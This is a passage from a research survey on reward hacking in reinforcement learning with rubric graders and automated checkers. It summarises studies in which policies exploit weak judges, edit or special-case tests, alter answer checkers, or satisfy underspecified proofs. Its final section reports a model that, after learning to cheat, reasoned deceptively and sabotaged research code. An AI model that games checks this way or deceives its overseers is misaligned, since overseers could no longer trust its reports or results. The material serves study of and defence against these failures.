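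Viswanathan and colleagues also saw an early sign of reward hacking when some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, they added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two causes of failure separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because only the grader differed, any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's came from how they applied the rubric.

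Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, using 300 test prompts in each field. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

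If a policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 40, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 10, the rate is 25%.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

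Larger policies had the same problem. The medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters that were trained with the weak grader also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of this rise could occur without the policy learning any new way to fool the grader. A grader that errs at random will switch some verdicts from "not met" to "met" between checks, and these switches make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows. The panel's scores are better evidence. When the policy was trained with the weak grader in medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's reward kept rising.

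HealthBench showed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its prompts using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well above the starting model. The other policy stayed close to its peak.

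The panel is also fallible. On about 3,200 verdicts per field, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of gpt-oss-120b's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the panel, although requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes this less likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The invented answers below illustrate each kind, using one criterion from the medical rubrics. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

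| Grading error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States that plasma increases more than red cell mass but leaves out hemodilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States only that hemoglobin concentration falls, and the grader infers the rest |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Discusses changes in blood during pregnancy in general |

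The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Even when a judgment is split into criteria, the grader still needs to read carefully, particularly when one criterion contains several requirements.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for faults that the rubrics did not cover. The panel compared the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

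| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

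The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more of the criteria for what an answer should include, its answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria the answers met.

The ratings depend partly on the prompt for judging without a rubric, which instructed the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No doctors made the same comparison. But a test on HealthBench fits the explanation that the rubrics left too much out. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and on its prompts the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

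Comparing the two graders gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical policy fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. Its rating of the science policy fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Better grading thus removed more than half of the decline in both fields. The rubrics cannot account for all of the remaining decline, because the strong grader also made mistakes.

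Even when each criterion in a rubric is sound, the way the rubric combines them can give a worse answer a higher score. Suppose a user describes the signs of a stroke, and the rubric gives five points for telling them to call an ambulance and one point for each of eight minor pieces of advice. An answer that includes all the minor advice but never mentions an ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62, while an answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 5/13, or 0.38.

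*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on such sums made a model's medical answers less appropriate than before, judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Grouping the training criteria, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length was not the main problem in this case.

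### Planted biases and the start of hacking

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins, because a judge has many biases and the true quality of an answer is unknown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, a training environment with one known bias. One judge scores the answer by the rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a chosen feature. This simulates grading errors without changing the rubric.

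The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with four planted preferences: certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They defined its start as the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

They also measured whether the feature was already more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of seeing the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of seeing it in a poor one.

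| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Hacking generally began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, presumably because training on the rubric reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Once a policy had found the bias, its use of the feature usually grew quickly, except for the format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly.

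The hacking also reduced the models' abilities. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 31.7 to 23.7. That model's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, barely changed.

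Wang and colleagues then built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began to spread. Over the six runs, the best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that judged each step separately failed to detect hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

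### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step before computing the reward. The trainer scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on steps that keep that criterion.

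On average, the method only rescales the reward gap between answers, but it adds more noise when the gap depends on a single criterion. Suppose answer A leads answer C by four points on one criterion, and answer B leads C by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is 2 for A's lead and 1 for B's. Yang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

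GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training of the Qwen3 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the models' answers on HealthBench-Hard and the science benchmark ResearchQA. The table gives the stronger judge's scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
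|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Every late score with dropout was below the peak the same model reached with the full rubric. A developer who could use the stronger judge would therefore do better to stop at that peak, and dropout is most useful to one who cannot tell when to stop. It requires no extra calls to the judge, which grades all the criteria together anyway.

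The medical gains are uncertain. Most settings had only one training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. The 8B policy's science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are less likely to be due to chance.

A trick can still earn reward under dropout if several criteria express the same requirement. With three near-duplicates and a dropout rate of 50%, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit raises this to 50%. In the reported comparisons, this added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 4B medical policy was trained twice, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

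### Adding missing criteria and penalties

Dropout can make a judge's mistakes harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers per prompt, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version in each pair. It then writes about eight new criteria based on differences that the rubric doesn't cover.

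In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer which mentions that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about acids. Both receive full marks until comparing them reveals the difference.

Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on benchmarks including GPQA. The method requires eight extra model comparisons for every prompt at every step. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria in response to the policy's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins.

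Penalties more directly address the imbalance between including good material and avoiding bad material. The FORK reward in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for covering the rubric but also requires each part of the answer to be necessary and factually correct. On medical prompts from RubricHub, which also supplied Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, a policy trained only on coverage won 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model, while one trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rates were 22.1% and 74.1%. FORK shortened answers and kept coverage about the same, but it requires a separate grader for factual correctness.

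Listing a few likely mistakes in a rubric may not be enough. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not their rubrics included pitfalls to avoid. The researchers suggest that the model writing the rubrics could not predict the policy's actual errors. FORK checks everything the policy writes, so it does not depend on predicting errors.

### Stopping early without another judge

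Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The result is the self-internalization gap:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

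The average is per token. If a typical token has a probability of 20% with the rubric and 10% without it, Δ is −0.69. If the probability without the rubric rises to 16%, Δ rises to −0.22. A value near zero means that the policy already writes as it would if given the rubric.

In the four main runs, Δ and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop. In tests with three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint with the highest Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training reward. The improvement is small, but the method doesn't require an outside judge.

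Δ can show when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it cannot measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, Δ kept improving until near the end of training, yet judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model.

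## Whether a judge's test accuracy predicts its value as a reward

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set, because training a policy to find out whether the judge makes a good reward takes a lot of compute. The set contains several answers to each prompt, with the best one labeled, and accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge agrees with the label. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" to mean the difference between this accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on the judge. To measure the gap, researchers have to train policies with many judges and compare the policies' quality with the judges' accuracy.

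### Early correlation studies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified models. The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

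Accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website predicted these ratings best, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. But the study tested only nine reward models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found the best measures by comparing many. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

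Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, obtained more comparisons by building the errors in. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

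$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimized for the proxy and for the true reward. If the average true reward starts at 2 and rises to 5 after training on the proxy, or to 6 after training on the true reward, the share is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75.

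The proxy's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. The 90 pairs all come from ten reward models, which makes these figures less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs. Random label flips may also not produce the distinctive biases of real judges.

How informative test accuracy was also depended on which answers the test compared. For PPO, it was most informative when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones, and for best-of-N selection, when it compared middling answers with poor ones. This makes sense if the model soon stops producing poor answers during reinforcement learning, so the judge has to distinguish between good ones.

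### Better at predicting selection than training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven other benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

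They then trained the same model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which averaged about 60 on the tasks, so a developer would have gained little by choosing the highest-scoring of these.

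Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. They were trained from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though it shares a base model with Tulu. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and they found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

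One reason for the difference is that selection can change the answers only by a limited amount. Choosing the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N from the original policy, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy and produce answers unlike any in the test set.

Accuracy may predict training results better when the test closely matches the task. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to predict rewards from videos of simulated robots, and found that the models' accuracy on held-out runs correlated strongly with the performance of the robots trained on those rewards.

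### Similar accuracy, different policies

Two judges can agree with the labels equally often for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Their accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train Qwen3-8B, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

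The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons the judges gave for their correct verdicts. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The better answer is more sympathetic, but a judge prefers it because it has a bulleted list. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons like this, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to write lists instead of sympathetic answers. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but the comparison involves only two judges, and a judge's written reasons may not have determined its verdict.

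The rankings can even reverse. In the CodeScaler experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested five reward models. The table shows each model's score for choosing the best of eight programs, its accuracy on RM-Bench (a general benchmark for reward models), and the average score of the Qwen3-8B-Base policy trained with it as the reward.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 selection | RM-Bench | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
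| SkyworkRM-8B | 41.17 | 81.46 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.48 | 72.20 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.16 | 78.83 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.82 | 82.86 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.15 | 84.05 | 38.56 |

SkyworkRM beat AceCodeRM on both RM-Bench and best-of-8 selection but produced a worse policy when used as the training reward. CodeScaler-8B ranked first on both tests and in training, but among the other four models, the best-of-8 ranking was nearly the reverse of the training ranking. Across all five, the rank correlation with training results was 0.1 for best-of-8 selection and 0.7 for RM-Bench.

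Part of this reversal has causes other than how well the models rank programs. The syntax checks and score transformation described earlier closed about two thirds of the gap between SkyworkRM's policy and AceCodeRM's. The best-of-8 test also used programs from a different model, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, so the reward models ranked different kinds of programs in the test and in training.

### Judgment quality, ties and the resulting policies

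Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied the same question for judges that apply rubrics. They changed how a judge gives its verdicts, then evaluated both the verdicts and the policies trained on them. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger gpt-oss-20b, and the policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained each policy with each judge, separately on medical and science questions, which gave eight settings. The larger gpt-oss-120b graded each policy on two test sets, for 16 comparisons.

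| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often verdicts match the majority of three stronger models |
| Consistency | How often the judge's written critique supports its verdict, according to gpt-oss-120b |
| Repeatability | How often verdicts agree across five identical calls |
| Robustness | How often a verdict stays the same under strict, neutral and lenient instructions |
| Tie rate | The share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward |
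| Uniform groups | The share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward |

In one example, six of a group of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, the seventh has 0.6 and the last has 0. The eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 15 are tied, so the tie rate is 53.6%. GRPO still learns from the group because the rewards aren't all equal. The advantages are +0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. Training therefore strongly discourages the worst answer but cannot favor the best of the six tied answers.

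The researchers tested three changes to the judge: rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, giving the verdict before the critique instead of after, and grading each criterion in a separate call instead of all at once. The table shows how often each change improved a measure.

| Change | Better policy | Fewer ties | Higher accuracy | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
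| Verdict before critique | 12 of 16 | 2 of 8 | At least 5 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 |
| Separate calls | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Neither accuracy nor the tie rate explains all three results. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, switching to ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings but improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons. Fewer ties could explain that improvement, but not the one with the 3B judge, where giving the verdict first increased ties in all four settings and still improved the policy in all eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique can carry over into the verdict.

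An extreme case also suggests that ties can be fairly harmless. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, the tie rate was 69.4% over the first 80 steps, and 38.8% of groups were uniform. When it wrote a critique first, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. Yet the resulting policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test.

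Robustness to the grading instructions was the only one of these measures that usually improved with all three changes. Three changes are too few to show a correlation, but it is worth testing whether robustness predicts a judge's value as a reward. The robustness calculation also favors ratings over true/false verdicts, because it counts a one-point change in a rating as a tenth of a disagreement and a change from true to false as a full one.

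The policy gains were small, at most 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two test scores for each policy are not independent. If neither option were better, one of them would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons almost half the time. In a follow-up with a 7B policy and a 7B judge, ratings won three of four comparisons, giving the verdict before the critique also won three, and separate calls won two. No people graded the answers, so the policies may have partly learned what gpt-oss-120b prefers.

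Developers can also remove ties without changing the rating scale. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used a probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, as Liu and colleagues did for their rewards, instead of only the most likely rating. On runs by software agents, the usual method gave ties in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaging gave none. But breaking a tie doesn't always break it correctly. They compared one successful run with one failed run 100 times:

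| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average rating, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average rating, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Averaging recovered useful information but also introduced wrong rankings, which GRPO can magnify when all the scores are close. When Kwok and colleagues added such scores to a correctness reward for mathematics, Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps.

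### What to measure before training

The most useful check is how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones among the policy's own rollouts. Razin and colleagues point out that training uses the judge only on these answers, so accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. CodeScaler's AUC, for example, was 0.990 on its held-out set but 0.879 on rollouts from a training run. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, AUC was the best predictor among the measures based on checkable answers. The evidence for using the policy's own answers is less consistent. Wen and colleagues found that these answers gave a slightly higher correlation than other models' answers for PPO, but not for best-of-N selection. The spread of the judge's scores is also worth checking because it affects how fast the policy learns.

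There is weaker evidence that calibration predicts a judge's value as a reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the results of PPO, compared with 0.67 for accuracy on the same answers. The comparison of SWE-RM's two graders can't isolate the effect of calibration, because the graders also differed in AUC. Calibration matters more if the trainer compares scores with a fixed threshold or combines them with another reward.

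Ties are the easiest to measure because counting them requires no correct labels. When a high share of groups are uniform, much of the computation is wasted, but in the results above, a lower tie rate does not reliably produce a better policy.

Testing a judge on answers designed to fool it can reveal problems that don't show up in its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose from up to 32 programs, and many chose worse programs as the number increased, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model overrates. The best evidence that such tests predict what happens in training comes from the experiments on predicting loopholes. This evidence is direct but narrow, because the experiments used one small policy with planted tricks.

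All of these measurements can become outdated during training, even if the judge never changes. In the earlier example with correct, plainly wrong and flattering answers, a correct answer initially outscores a random wrong one 99% of the time. That rate falls to 82% at t = 3 and 11% at t = 7, as flattering answers make up more of the wrong ones. It drops below 50% at about t = 4.7, while the policy's accuracy is still rising toward its peak near t = 7. A developer who relied on the original 99% figure would miss this decline, which repeated checks on new rollouts would reveal before the policy's accuracy began to fall.

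## How tests and answer checkers are themselves gamed

A fair comparison of judges and tests must include the tests' failures. A check may be incomplete and pass some wrong answers, or the policy may be able to tamper with it. Even a complete and protected check usually measures only correctness, so it can pass answers that are correct but poor. Answer matching and noisy repository tests also reject good answers, as described earlier, but those errors mostly slow learning. Wrongly accepted answers are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce them.

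### Checks that cover too little

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes training on puzzles in which the model sees labeled examples and has to state the rule behind them, for instance that trains with red cars go east. The verifier checked only whether the output gave each example the right label. The trained policies stopped stating rules and listed the labels one by one. Such a list passes the check but can't classify a train that isn't on it.

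Formal verification should be much harder to fool than unit tests, which cover only a few inputs. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, a developer writes a specification, a logical statement of what the program must do. An automated prover checks that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used the prover's verdicts as the reward for training open-weight models with GRPO on problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

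Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the prover accepts the proof because the proof is valid. The flaw is that the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

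After removing underspecified and vulnerable tasks, Tan trained a policy that could revise its programs over several turns in response to the prover's messages. Its pass rate on the refined benchmark rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training procedure changed, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from cheating. The 31.1% is still better evidence of skill, because fewer of the refined tasks could be passed without solving them.

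Writing a complete specification takes a lot of work. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check an advanced mathematical result by computer, in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem.

### Tests that the policy can change

Software agents often work in the same file system as their tests, so they can edit a test instead of fixing the program. This cheating is usually hard to count, because an honest solution and a cheat can both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by taking tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changing the tests to contradict the task description. If the description says that a function should return 4, for example, a changed test might expect 5. An honest solution fails the changed tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

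GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which researchers had altered a single expected result so that a correct solution would fail. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that recognized the tested inputs and treated them differently. Making the tests read-only prevents the edits, but models can still write programs that treat the tested inputs differently. Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating to nearly zero.

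*ImpossibleBench* tests models after training, so it does not show how they learned to cheat. Researchers built *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 testbed, to study this. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also alter the code that checks its answer. The researchers compute the true reward separately by checking the arithmetic, so they can tell whether the model solved the problem or manipulated the check.

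They found that cheating can begin before reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one, and some of those answers may contain cheats. When only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheats, the model learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of tasks. This fits the exposure formula from the section on model graders, in which a trick's risk depends on how often the policy produces it and how often the grader accepts it. Even a small share of examples can make a policy that almost never produced a trick produce it often enough for training to reinforce it.

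### What a correct check leaves out

A program that passes every test can still be a bad contribution to a project. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 examples with unit tests and human-written fixes. They prompted the model to correct the code rather than rewrite it from scratch. Training on the tests alone made the model more accurate, but it learned to rewrite whole programs anyway. A programmer then has to review the entire rewrite to find out what was wrong with the original.

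To discourage this, the researchers trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell human fixes from the policy's. If the program passes the tests, the reward is D, the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the fix. If it fails, the reward is zero. The table shows the rewards for four invented fixes.

| Fix | Tests | D | Reward | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage from combined reward |
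|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Pass | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.00 | +1.68 |
| Full rewrite | Pass | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.15 |
| Small edit | Fail | 0.9 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Full rewrite | Fail | 0.1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

The two working fixes receive the same score from the tests. The combined reward strongly favors the small edit and makes the working rewrite slightly less likely. A fix that looks human-written but fails the tests still earns no reward.

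With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone, and edit sizes closely matched those of human fixes. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. The discriminator is a proxy that works well here because it covers only what the tests miss.

It also helped when the verifier itself was flawed. Damani and colleagues used the Countdown-Code task with a checker that the policy could exploit. Training on the checker alone collapsed into cheating, while adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating. The mathematics suggests why. An ideal discriminator gives an output the score

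$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

where ρ is how often people produce that kind of output and π is how often the policy does. If a cheat appears in 45% of the policy's passing answers and 5% of the human ones, its score is 0.1. If people never cheat, the score is zero. This protection depends on clean demonstrations, so the kind of leak studied in *Countdown-Code* would weaken it.

Checking only the final answer can also reward poor reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examined two problems that each have a single best solution: choosing activities that don't overlap, and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Several versions of the reward improved scores, but often by reinforcing superficial shortcuts instead of teaching new ways to reason. The check was correct, but it measured something narrower than the ability the researchers wanted.

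### What learning to cheat does elsewhere

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that cheating on tests can have effects beyond bad code. Better tests may therefore not be enough to contain the damage. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and knew to be vulnerable.

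The model learned to cheat, and its behavior also became worse on tests unrelated to the training tasks, where it deceived and attempted sabotage although nobody had trained it to do either. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, planning to hide harmful aims with a reassuring answer. When asked to work on code for research into reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

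After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, which involve acting through tools over many steps. Three remedies worked better, including preventing the model from cheating and making the safety training more varied.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers argue that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behavior, so learning to cheat strengthens that behavior too, and that allowing the cheat in the prompt weakens this association. However, the reward remains as easy to exploit as before, so the policy may still learn little about the task.

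The experiment was designed to produce cheating, so its rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. The effect has also appeared outside Anthropic's environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misalignment in other models that had learned to cheat, including Olmo-7b, although the results were mixed.

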